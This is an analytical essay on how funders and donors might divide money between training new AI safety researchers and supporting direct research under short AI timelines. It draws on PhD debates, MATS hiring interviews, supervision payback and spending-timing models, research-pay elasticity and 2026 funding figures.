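Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in 2023 that timelines should matter little when deciding whether to do a doctorate. He used a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 41% chance of arriving more than six years later and a 9% chance of having arrived already. Without the 9%, a six-year delay would preserve 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, even if all work after AGI arrived were useless. A doctorate would then be worth it if it made the person a little more than twice as effective. Lawsen thought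 that personal fit could easily make that much difference, and that such forecasts are too unreliable to take literally.

Lawsen also denied that a doctorate delays useful work by six years. He argued that a doctoral student is more like a junior researcher than a pupil, and pointed to a useful paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his doctorate. People who skip the degree usually spend their first years learning too, and may end up on a different path instead of reaching the same job six years sooner. That last argument matters most for our donor. If it takes five years to produce a senior researcher through a doctorate and four through a job, the extra year removes 21% of the productive years when the median time to transformative AI is three years, and 6% when it is twelve. A short deadline is therefore a strong reason not to fund any five-year route, but only a weak reason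 to prefer one route of about that length to another.

How much research a student contributes during training depends on the topic. A commenter on Gleave's essay, who has a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, warned that five years outside AI safety are mostly wasted, and guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time learning to develop and judge research programmes. Others replied that students can do safety research for the degree. Lawsen himself noted that if transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current systems, which are harder to study at a university than at a company.

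### Growth of the field

The most serious objection to Lawsen was that he treated a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. One critic estimated that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year, and would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. Each additional person tends to add less as the community grows. Some research also has to wait for earlier results, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. On this view, an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later.

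The formula can include this effect by assuming that growth of 15% a year reduces the value of each person's work in proportion. With a twelve-year median, the risk of early arrival reduces a five-year trainee's value to 75% of that of somebody already senior. Growth alone would reduce it to 50%, and the two together reduce it to 37%. The one-year recruit is then worth 2.2 times as much as the trainee, compared with 1.26 times without growth. Ord agrees that neglect can sometimes matter more than the chance of being too late.

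Lawsen agreed that the effect belonged in the calculation but gave reasons to think it was smaller. Researchers working close to the deadline will know much more about what the dangerous systems look like. If the field grows mostly by adding junior people who need direction, research leads may even become more valuable. He also argued that a doctorate removes the most junior years of a career and leaves the later, better ones. These arguments are fairly convincing for senior researchers, who are scarce, and a 15% annual decline is probably too steep for them. It may be about right for people who will carry out projects that others designed.

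The critic conceded that moving a median from 25 years to 20 should hardly affect the decision. The formula supports this, since a six-year delay leaves 85% of the value with a 25-year median and 81% with a 20-year one. But the same delay leaves 71% with a twelve-year median and only 25% with a three-year one, where a doctorate would have to make someone four times as effective to justify the delay. Lawsen's conclusion was reasonable for people who expected AI in a decade or more, but it is much harder to defend for anyone who accepts the shortest forecasts of late 2026.

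Being able to leave a PhD early reduces the risk somewhat. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises students to treat the degree as a trial, and its author decided before enrolling to reconsider the choice later. Leaving early helps only if the warning comes well before transformative AI arrives. The wait of about nine months between applying and starting removes 16% of the productive years if the median time until transformative AI is three years, and 4% if it is twelve.

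### Plans for 2027, 2032 and 2042

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposes a way to choose a plan without settling on one date. Its author had met many newcomers who came to believe in short timelines and dropped everything for urgent projects, often without the skills to contribute much. The essay suggests that they write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe, multiply that by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest score.

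The table shows an example with invented probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% for when transformative AI arrives. Someone can start as an assistant now and produce one unit of research a year, train for two years and then produce two units a year, or take a five-year doctorate and then produce three a year. The totals cover research produced from the end of 2026 to the end of the year transformative AI arrives.

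| Plan | Arrival in 2027 (30%) | Arrival in 2032 (40%) | Arrival in 2042 (30%) | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, the best plan for 2027 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Train for two years, the best plan for 2032 | 0 | 8 | 28 | 11.6 |
| Five-year doctorate, the best plan for 2042 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 11.1 |

The two-year option comes out slightly ahead when every plan gets credit for all three dates. If each plan gets credit only for the date it was designed for, the scores are 0.3, 3.2 and 9.9, and the doctorate wins easily, but this ignores how useful two years of training would be if AI arrived in 2042. Anyone who uses the method should therefore fill in the whole table. A small change in the probabilities could reverse the two-year option's lead, and the example assumes that a unit of research is equally valuable in every year.

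The essay was a quick sketch, written in half an hour after a few hours of thought, and readers found several problems with it. One reader, who expected AGI within five years, thought the three dates would mislead people and suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. The author answered that the dates were only a default based on common opinion in the field and people could choose their own. Anyone doing the exercise now would have to move them, since 2027 is less than a month away. Another reader said newcomers overestimate how long they need, and pointed to a few people who had made useful contributions within their first year, although most of them already had a background in machine learning.

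Another criticism was that planning as if each possible date were certain leaves no reason to learn more about when AI will arrive. In practice, people can learn by following a plan, both about when AI will arrive and about whether they are good at research. A few months in a fellowship may show someone that they should not spend five years on a doctorate, which is most useful to people who were about to start one.

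## What supervision costs and when it pays back

Productive years measure what a trainee may contribute, but not the time other people spend training them. A newcomer needs a supervisor, and a good supervisor is usually a senior researcher, whom the field is already short of. In the laboratory with the unreliable grader, a senior researcher who spends the afternoon on a junior's test plan can't spend it looking for the next flaw.

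Marius Hobbhahn wrote *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work for senior EAs?* in 2022, the year before he founded Apollo Research. He thought it plausible that some senior people should mainly mentor to help the community grow in the long term. But he pointed out that AI and the next pandemic could arrive before the community has grown, and he was very unsure how to balance mentoring and direct work.

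### What employers told MATS

The best evidence on the field's shortage of supervisors comes from MATS, which held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and most were founders or leaders of teams or programmes.

Technical organisations reported that they have too few senior people who can supervise well. Even organisations with money to hire are limited, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Many therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute at once. Because a bad hire uses up scarce senior time, managers rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked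 with the candidate. They find these more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

This makes the shortage hard to fix, because juniors who can't get supervision have trouble gaining the independence that employers want. One reader of the findings asked where juniors should look for organisations with more capacity. The question is pressing because 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the published evidence. If they all stayed in the field and each senior researcher supervised two of them, they would need 1,000 to 1,250 supervisors.

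Some interviewees told MATS they wanted to watch candidates for longer before hiring them. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let a programme screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. Managers also asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. To improve training, interviewees proposed giving fellows large shared codebases to practise on and a broader grounding in how AI may develop and which dangers are plausible. They recommended placements inside real policy processes for people going into governance.

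Most of these ideas would help employers find the juniors who need the least supervision. Senior researchers would waste less time on poor matches, but the ideas wouldn't create many new supervisors.

The interviews show what employers believe but don't measure the size of the shortage. MATS calls the results a synthesis of impressions, rarely says how many interviewees held a view, and gives no figure for the hours of supervision a junior needs. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and one person, John Teichman, conducted and analysed all the interviews. MATS also asked for donations in the same write-up, but the main finding is more believable because MATS trains juniors and gains little by reporting that employers can't absorb them.

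Supervision is one of several limits. Some large organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to grow but that internal headcount rules stopped them. AI companies use their own engineers for many of the jobs that put safety research into products, because the work takes years of industry experience. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many admit less than 3% of applicants. Either they are turning away good people by mistake or good applicants are rarer than the number of applicants suggests. The review otherwise agrees with MATS about the shortage of mentors, but relies so much on MATS's publications that it adds little independent support.

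### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS had done a similar exercise in the winter and spring of 2024, with 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) sorts researchers into three types. Connectors devise new ways of thinking about the problem and experiments to test them. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful but do the most good by managing people and projects.

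Most employers wanted Iterators, and organisations of 10 to 30 staff especially wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted more Connectors, because a small organisation typically forms around one founder's ideas and needs people to carry them out. MATS had started the project to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was the main thing holding the field back. It found that the claim was only somewhat accurate and applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there soft skills often mattered more than deep insight.

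The 2025 interviews put much more weight on the shortage of senior people, and most of the technical organisations in them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, partly because of AI tools. This doesn't establish that the shortage worsened, because the two rounds covered different organisations. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't specifically checked.

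The 2024 interviews suggest that supervisors benefit sooner from training some types of researcher than others. According to yams and colleagues, someone with proven technical ability can become a useful Iterator fairly quickly, given a problem and a supportive community, although an outside hire may still need six months or more of study. AI companies had long backlogs of experiments for such people. Connectors develop mainly through regular argument with experts who have little time, and they produce little while they learn. A senior researcher who trains an Iterator gets help within a year or so, while one who trains a Connector may wait many years for someone who can set a new research direction.

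### A payback model

A simple model shows when supervision returns more senior time than it uses. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a senior researcher spends a quarter of their time for four years supervising two juniors, and each junior has a one in ten chance of becoming senior because of this help. That figure excludes cases where the junior would have become senior anyway.

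If transformative AI doesn't arrive in the meantime, the supervision takes one senior-year by the end of 2030. From then on, the two juniors together supply an average of 0.2 senior researchers, so they make up that year after another five years, at the end of 2035. The outcome depends heavily on luck. In 81% of cases, neither junior becomes senior because of the help. In most of the rest, one does and makes up the senior-year within a year.

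To allow for early arrival, keep the constant yearly chance and let s be the chance that AI has not arrived when the supervision ends. This is 2^(−T/M) for T years of supervision and a median wait of M years. Let f be the share of the senior researcher's time that goes into supervision, n the number of juniors and q the chance that each becomes senior through the help. Then

expected cost = f × (M/ln 2) × (1 − s)

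expected return = n × q × (M/ln 2) × s.

With a median of three years, s is 40%. Supervision takes an expected 0.65 senior-years, less than one because AI may arrive and cut it short, and returns an expected 0.34, about half of what goes in. With a median of twelve years, s is 79%, and supervision takes an expected 0.89 senior-years and returns 2.75, about three times as much.

M/ln 2 appears in both lines, so it cancels. Supervision produces a net gain if n × q × s exceeds f × (1 − s). The table shows this comparison for different success rates.

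| Chance that each junior becomes senior through the help | Return, median 3 years (cost 0.65) | Return, median 12 years (cost 0.89) | Median wait at which supervision breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 1.37 | 8.2 years |
| 10% | 0.34 | 2.75 | 4.7 years |
| 20% | 0.69 | 5.50 | 2.9 years |
| 30% | 1.03 | 8.24 | 2.3 years |

With a twelve-year median, supervision is worthwhile if the success rate is above about 3%, which includes every rate in the table. With a three-year median, the success rate must be at least 19%.

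Better selection of juniors, including through the hiring managers' proposals, might help to reach 19%, but stronger juniors are also more likely to become senior without help. In 2024, yams and colleagues wrote that picking applicants who were already 90% of the way there was more reliable for MATS than training even a very fast learner from scratch. A programme that selects like this will have impressive alumni and may well save them some time, but it isn't responsible for the first 90% of their progress. A supervisor who wants to make the most difference should look for people who are close to independence but stuck without help, though they are probably harder to identify than people who will succeed anyway.

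### The juniors' own output

So far, the model leaves out everything juniors produce before they become senior. Only the extra output that results from supervision should count. If supervision raises each junior's output by 10% of what a senior researcher produces, the expected return with a three-year median rises from 0.34 to 0.87, well above the 0.65 spent on supervision. An increase of 6% would be enough to match the 0.65. At 12.5% each, the two juniors' extra output makes up for the quarter of the senior researcher's time as it is spent, so supervision is worthwhile whenever AI arrives, even if neither junior becomes senior.

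If transformative AI is near, whether juniors do enough work to make up for the time spent supervising them matters more than the success rate. A senior researcher with a long list of well-defined experiments can probably get that much extra work out of two capable juniors, so taking them on makes sense even if transformative AI arrives in 2028. A senior researcher whose juniors are each looking for their own new agenda can't count on it. With short timelines, donors should therefore prefer training in which juniors work on the supervisor's problems, although that is poor practice at choosing problems and may lower their chance of becoming senior.

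### Making supervision cheaper

In the model, supervising two juniors takes a quarter of the senior researcher's time, which is ten hours of a 40-hour week, or five for each junior. Gleave and colleagues suggest a minimum of an hour every other week, a tenth as much. Their figure covers only time with the mentor, who also has to read drafts, check results and write references. Even so, supervision could take much less time than it does in the model. If it takes an eighth of the senior researcher's time instead of a quarter, and works just as well, the expected cost with a three-year median drops to 0.33, slightly below the return of 0.34.

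An hour of supervision may also take less than an hour away from research. Many people can manage only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and if they meet their juniors after those hours, they may lose little research time. But an hour-long meeting in the middle of the morning can take more than an hour away from research.

Research managers can also save senior researchers time by keeping projects on schedule and helping with planning, careers and personal problems. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) notes that they need some familiarity with the field but needn't be great researchers, and that former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can be excellent at the job. They are hard to find, because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. Research managers probably can't replace a senior researcher's judgement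 about which ideas are promising, so supervision still takes some senior time.

The model leaves out the fact that new senior researchers can also supervise juniors. If every senior researcher always had two juniors on these terms, the number of senior researchers would grow by about 4% a year, before subtracting those who leave. That would add up over decades but make little difference by 2030.

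### The multiplier argument

Funders who favour capacity building usually start from a more optimistic calculation. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team at the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asks readers to imagine spending a little time either on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend nearly doubles the reader's lifetime impact. Bergal says the argument depends on how good the reader's own direct work would have been and how easily people of similar talent can be persuaded.

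The argument also depends on how soon the friend becomes useful. If training takes five years and the median time to transformative AI is three years, the friend's expected useful career is only 31% as long as the reader's. Someone also has to spend time supervising the friend, which a recruiter can easily overlook because the supervisor may work at a different organisation.

Bergal concentrates on whether persuasion works. Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. Respondents were asked to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. A quarter mentioned a university group, 20% mentioned 80,000 Hours, and 12% mentioned the effective altruism community's EAG and EAGx conferences.

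Bergal acknowledges the survey's biases. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves. Respondents knew that the funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, so she warns against treating them as current. The survey also leaves out most people who attended the same groups and then did something else. Some of those who credit a university group would have found the field without it.

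Bergal asked people about their careers, and a few of their answers give a better idea of how large such effects are. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that being around people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety sped her up by about six months. For a future senior researcher, starting six months earlier adds 12% to productive years with a three-year median and 3% with a twelve-year one, which is useful but far from a doubling. Other people reported much larger effects. Adam Kaufman thinks that without the Harvard AI safety group he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do, and that one conversation at a retreat probably got him his job at the research nonprofit Redwood Research.

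### Attracting people and producing senior researchers

The survey is good evidence that groups, advice and events bring people into the field, but it provides little evidence about what turns them into senior researchers. Only 2% of respondents named MATS, which was still new at the time, and another 2% named Redwood's training bootcamps. If the number of supervised places is fixed, an extra applicant who gets one displaces someone else, and the field gains only the difference in quality between the two. That difference may be small, since thousands of people already apply to fellowships.

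But some recruits create places for others. Ryan Kidd joined an effective altruism group during his physics doctorate in Australia, and a 2022 workshop brought him to Berkeley. He told Bergal that the workshop gave him the confidence to expand MATS, which he has co-led since late that year. Recruiting one person like him can matter more than recruiting fifty more applicants. Bergal argues that many of the people whom larger AI safety organisations are now only just hiring would do more good by founding or helping to build a capacity-building organisation.

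She also interviewed two leaders at Redwood, neither of whom works mainly on capacity building. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, thinks such work has gone well and encourages his staff to take part in it. He didn't know how many of those new hires could build an organisation, but thought any who could should strongly consider it. He also said that Redwood and MATS have different philosophies of how to get more research done, and that it is very unclear which is better. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that the field does too little capacity building. He wants people who do direct work to spend more time on it, because he thinks the two complement each other.

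Their opinions are some evidence, since both lead a research organisation that could use the same people. But Bergal chose whom to ask, and her team gave over $150 million for capacity building in 2025. She doesn't claim to have a rigorous way of comparing capacity building with direct work. In 2021 she thought capacity-building grants did several times as much good as technical ones, perhaps ten times. She still thinks people underrate capacity building, but says the opportunities in technical research have improved a lot. She acknowledges that bad capacity building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting important ideas or giving power to people who make the field worse.

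One commenter on Bergal's essay, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who expected AI to be better than top experts in 2028, would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Another answered that people don't need five years of research experience to contribute, especially with AI models to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Bergal conceded that the first commenter's objection applies to some extent to work with school pupils. But she said that other people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after becoming engaged with AI safety. That fits the 2024 interview findings on Iterators, and it means that capacity building can produce useful work before 2030. Most of that work would come from juniors under supervision, though, so it depends on having enough supervisors.

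### How a whole movement might divide its people

Economists have a standard way to study choices between producing now and building the capacity to produce more later. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) applies it to a social movement that can put its people and money into direct work or recruitment. Its money can also earn interest, and some of its members leave or die each year.

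Sempere and Trammell find that the number of members in what they call a patient movement eventually levels off, and that the shares of members doing direct work and recruiting become constant. Spending on both activities keeps growing, but almost always at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. Which one depends on where money substitutes better for people. Our donor can't take a ratio from the model, because the shares depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how fast members leave and how quickly recruitment gets harder.

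A movement is patient if

δ < r − γη,

where r is the return on its investments, γ is the growth rate of labour productivity, and η measures how quickly additional direct work loses value. The discount rate δ includes any preference for earlier benefits plus the yearly risk that the movement loses everything, for example in a catastrophe. Suppose that investments return 6% a year, productivity grows by 3%, and η is 1. The movement is then patient only if δ is below 3%.

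If research loses its value when transformative AI arrives, δ has to include the yearly chance of arrival. That chance is 5.6% if the median arrival date is twelve years away and 21% if it is three years away, so a movement with either forecast counts as impatient in this model. On these figures, the main result applies only if the median is more than about 23 years away. Unless transformative AI is a long way off, the model therefore gives little support to the argument that the field should recruit patiently because recruits bring in more recruits.

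The levelling-off also depends on how recruitment works. Sempere and Trammell explain that the movement levels off if it loses a fixed percentage of its members each year while recruitment becomes steadily harder in a way that extra money can't offset. If money could always buy more recruits, the movement could grow indefinitely, and recruitment would look more attractive.

Two other simplifications in the model matter for alignment research. It treats all members as identical, so a new recruit is as good as a veteran, needs no training and takes up nobody's time. This makes recruitment look better than it is. The model also assumes that the movement can't lower δ through its own work, although reducing the risk of catastrophe is much of the point of alignment research. This leaves out one of the main reasons to do direct work early.

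A reader suggested that direct work should also attract recruits, since people are more likely to join a movement that is doing valuable things. Sempere and Trammell hadn't included this effect but agreed that it might be important. It would favour direct work over explicit recruitment. A grant to a research group that publishes good results and takes on two juniors may therefore also pay for some recruiting and training, without anyone having to leave research to run a programme.

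## How fast money can become research

Before research can begin, a funder has to commit the money and pay it out, and the grantee has to spend it on people and equipment. The commitment can be very fast. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, decides on its smallest ones in five days on average, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, describes a $10 million grant that the funder approved twelve days after the first conversation. The money will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman still has to set up the institute and find the mathematicians, who will then need time to learn the field.

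### What money buys within months

Computing power is probably the quickest thing to buy, since a group can rent it and run larger experiments within weeks. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists in *Funders* a $600,000 grant for computing that it received in July 2026. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. How much such gifts help depends on what a group lacks. If the laboratory with the unreliable grader has designed ten tests but has enough computing for only two, more computing will bring results this month, but if it has designed only two tests, the extra computing will go unused.

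Organizations can hire engineers and support staff within a few months because other industries have already trained plenty of them. Longer contracts also help fairly soon, because a researcher with three years of funding spends less time applying for grants and can risk a two-year project. Funders can also add senior research time without training anyone, by paying someone else to teach a professor's classes. A professor who spends a third of the year teaching would gain four months a year for research if relieved of all teaching, starting next term if the university agrees.

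Money can't quickly produce more people who know which ten tests to design. Large grants may persuade established scientists to change topic, but this is expensive. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also says that organisations need time to plan, hire and expand, so money today is worth more than money in two years.

### Why more pay may bring few more researchers

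When qualified people are scarce, employers with new money compete for the same people and drive up their pay. Economists describe this with the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1%. Supply is inelastic if that figure is below one.

Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings only 0.25% more researchers. The number of researchers then grows in proportion to pay^0.25, and the total wage bill in proportion to pay^1.25. If funders double the wage bill, pay rises by 74% (2^(1/1.25) ≈ 1.74) and the number of researchers by 15%. A field of 100 senior researchers earning $200,000 each would become a field of 115 earning $348,000. The extra $20 million a year works out to over $1.3 million for each additional researcher, because most of it goes to raises for the original 100.

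Our donor's million would raise the field's wage bill by 5% for a year and add about one researcher. The group that received it could hire nearly five people at the new rate of pay and might report five new jobs, but nearly four of those people would otherwise have worked for another employer in the field.

The 0.25 is an illustration, as nobody has measured the elasticity for alignment researchers. If it were 4, pay would rise by 15% and the number of researchers by 74%. The supply of software engineers may be closer to that case, because alignment research employs a small share of them. The supply of senior alignment researchers is probably even less elastic than 0.25 over one year, but it should be much more elastic over ten, because better pay attracts newcomers and some of them become senior. If transformative AI arrives in three years, most of that response will come too late.

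Even when higher pay attracts nobody new, it may stop a senior researcher from leaving for a better-paid job building more capable AI. Coefficient Giving pays for higher salaries partly so that its grantees can compete for talent. However, some of the competition is with other people working on safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

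### What happened when the US spent more on science

The best-known evidence that research money can end up as higher pay is Goolsbee's (1998) study of US government research spending, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most such spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that government spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the spending's effectiveness by 30 to 50%, in which case a programme expected to buy 100 units of research buys between 67 and 77. Higher wages also make research more expensive for companies that get no government money, so they do less of it.

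Goolsbee's data, which *Rerouting the pork barrel* dates to 1968–1994, cover a whole national workforce. Alignment research is a much smaller field and can draw people from neighbouring ones, so its supply of researchers should be more elastic than a country's. Few people can already lead alignment projects, though, and their supply may be less elastic than the national supply in Goolsbee's data.

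Yearly spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the number of postdocs, junior scientists who work in someone else's laboratory, rose rapidly while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Much of the increase in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad, so the quickest way to expand was to bring in people already trained elsewhere. By a different count, the gap was smaller, with postdocs in biology up by 18% and senior life-science faculty up by 13%.

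After the growth stopped, the NIH budget lost value. By 2007, it was worth 10.9% less than at its peak, again allowing for research costs, while scientists who had entered during the boom were applying for their own grants. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate fell from 35% to 24% for applicants who had held a grant before, and from 21% to 15% for those who had not. Young researchers suffered most because they had trained for independent jobs that the system had not created.

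Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. An earlier comparison of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant also found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published, although the effect was larger for younger scientists. None of this proves that the money achieved little, because nobody knows what would have happened without it, and paper counts don't measure whether the papers got better.

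Freeman and Van Reenen think a slower increase would have produced more research for the money. Opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption grows with the square of the number opened in a year, opening five at once causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes a total of five.

That advice assumes there is time to wait. If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, opening one laboratory a year instead of all five now loses 34% of the expected years of work if the median arrival is three years away, and 11% if it is twelve. A near deadline therefore justifies a good deal of waste. It also weakens Freeman and Van Reenen's argument that the younger of two equally good applicants should be favoured because they have more years left to use what they learn from the project.

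### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how quickly a funder should spend to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. They imagine a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion at the start. Each year it can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. The model tracks the funder's stocks of money, research and influence.

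Savings earn a return, which starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%. Research grows with spending, but with diminishing returns, and slowly becomes outdated. With Cook and Corlouer's preferred numbers,

yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research.

Doubling the research budget in a given year produces only 23% more new research, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. Influence works similarly but fades much faster, with half of it gone in under three years. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

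Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This gives an S-shaped curve, where S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance of success is one half, and l sets how steep the curve is around that point. A little more research hardly matters on the flat bottom of the curve, where a poorly prepared funder starts, but it matters a lot in the steep middle. A funder with little money may therefore do best to save until it can afford to reach the middle, while a richer one should spend heavily to get there soon. The best plan has the highest average chance of success across all possible arrival dates, after a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless.

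The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year until 2030, depending on the median date for AGI and how hard it is to make AGI safe.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In 2022 funders were spending at most about 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should probably spend faster. Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random and looked for a fixed spending rate that did well on average. The best was 4–6% a year, still above what funders were spending but far below the highest rates in the table.

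The direction of the result is more believable than the percentages, because the model has about 40 adjustable inputs and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. The shortest median timeline to transformative AI in the table was eight years at the time, but some forecasters now expect it within three. Shorter timelines should raise the best spending rate, provided the money can still buy useful research that quickly.

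Cook and Corlouer also consider a late warning, or "fire alarm", from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If the warning comes six months ahead and the funder spends a tenth of its remaining money in that time, the value of the best plan is 36% higher than with no warning. If it comes a year ahead and the funder spends a fifth, the value is 56% higher. The warning also makes it better to spend faster beforehand, which surprised Cook and Corlouer.

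They expect money to buy very little extra research after the warning. Doubling the research budget at that point produces only 3.5% more, because probably just a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, will have the information and tools to do anything useful. However, the sizes of the gains are unreliable because they depend on the unit used to measure spending. The model raises spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. If the funder counts in millions, $100 million buys about three times as much research before the warning as after, but if it counts in billions, the same sum seems to buy more after.

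### What a training delay would change

In Cook and Corlouer's first model, the research stock includes skilled safety researchers, technical knowledge and safe AI models. A dollar spent on research increases the whole stock immediately, so the funder can, in effect, buy a senior researcher as quickly as an hour of computing. Their second model has a single stock of skills, people, knowledge and trust, which the funder builds up and then uses for urgent work. New people are useful immediately in that model too.

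To add the delay, split the research budget between direct work, which pays off now, and training, which pays off after L years if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Suppose both have the same diminishing returns as in the original model and would be equally valuable without a delay. The funder would then divide its money equally. With a delay, the value of training falls to s, the chance that the trainee finishes in time, and the best ratio of training to direct spending becomes

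s^(1/(1 − 0.3)).

With a five-year lead time, training's share of the budget drops from one half to 16% if the median wait is three years (s = 31%) and to 40% if it is twelve (s = 75%). With a one-year lead time, training's share is 42% even if the median wait is three years. The funder never stops paying for training, because the first few places are very productive and AI might arrive late. The calculation leaves out what trainees produce while they learn, which would raise training's share, and the supervision they need, which would lower it.

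The delay also affects when to fund training. If the funder knew that AI would arrive in exactly twelve years, five-year training would be worth paying for only in the first seven. In the last five, all the money should go to people who were already senior, or nearly so, and to whatever helped them work faster. Since the funder doesn't know the date, it should shift money gradually from training to direct work as its median estimate of the arrival date gets closer.

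The change matters most for the late warning. Nobody who starts training six months before the deadline will be senior in time, so a funder's savings can only buy computing and staff for existing senior researchers. If there are too few of them, the savings will be hard to use. A funder that plans to spend heavily at the last moment therefore needs to have paid for training years earlier. This fits Forethought's view that funders have more leverage on medium timelines than on very short ones.

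### How much money there is now

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is also giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years.

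The 13 funders that Manifund lists add up to about $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Both totals include policy work as well as alignment research, and both count some money twice because funders give to one another. Some of the 2026 figures are estimates. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total but had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. Even so, commitments have probably about tripled in a year.

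The 13 funders together have only about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including support staff, or one for every $13 million. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. Grantmaking is thus another job that depends on scarce judgement, and some people who could do it well could also lead research.

Much more money may come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the resulting charitable commitments at about $144 billion. About half is in a fund the company controls, and the rest is employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts. The seven founders have separately promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the offer price, but these promises are not legally binding.

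Little of this money can reach researchers yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until November, and the company's fund has no timetable for making grants. Employees can also leave donations in accounts that never have to pay out. Kumar Garg of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Nobody knows how much will go to alignment research, since the donors' interests range from global health to animal welfare.

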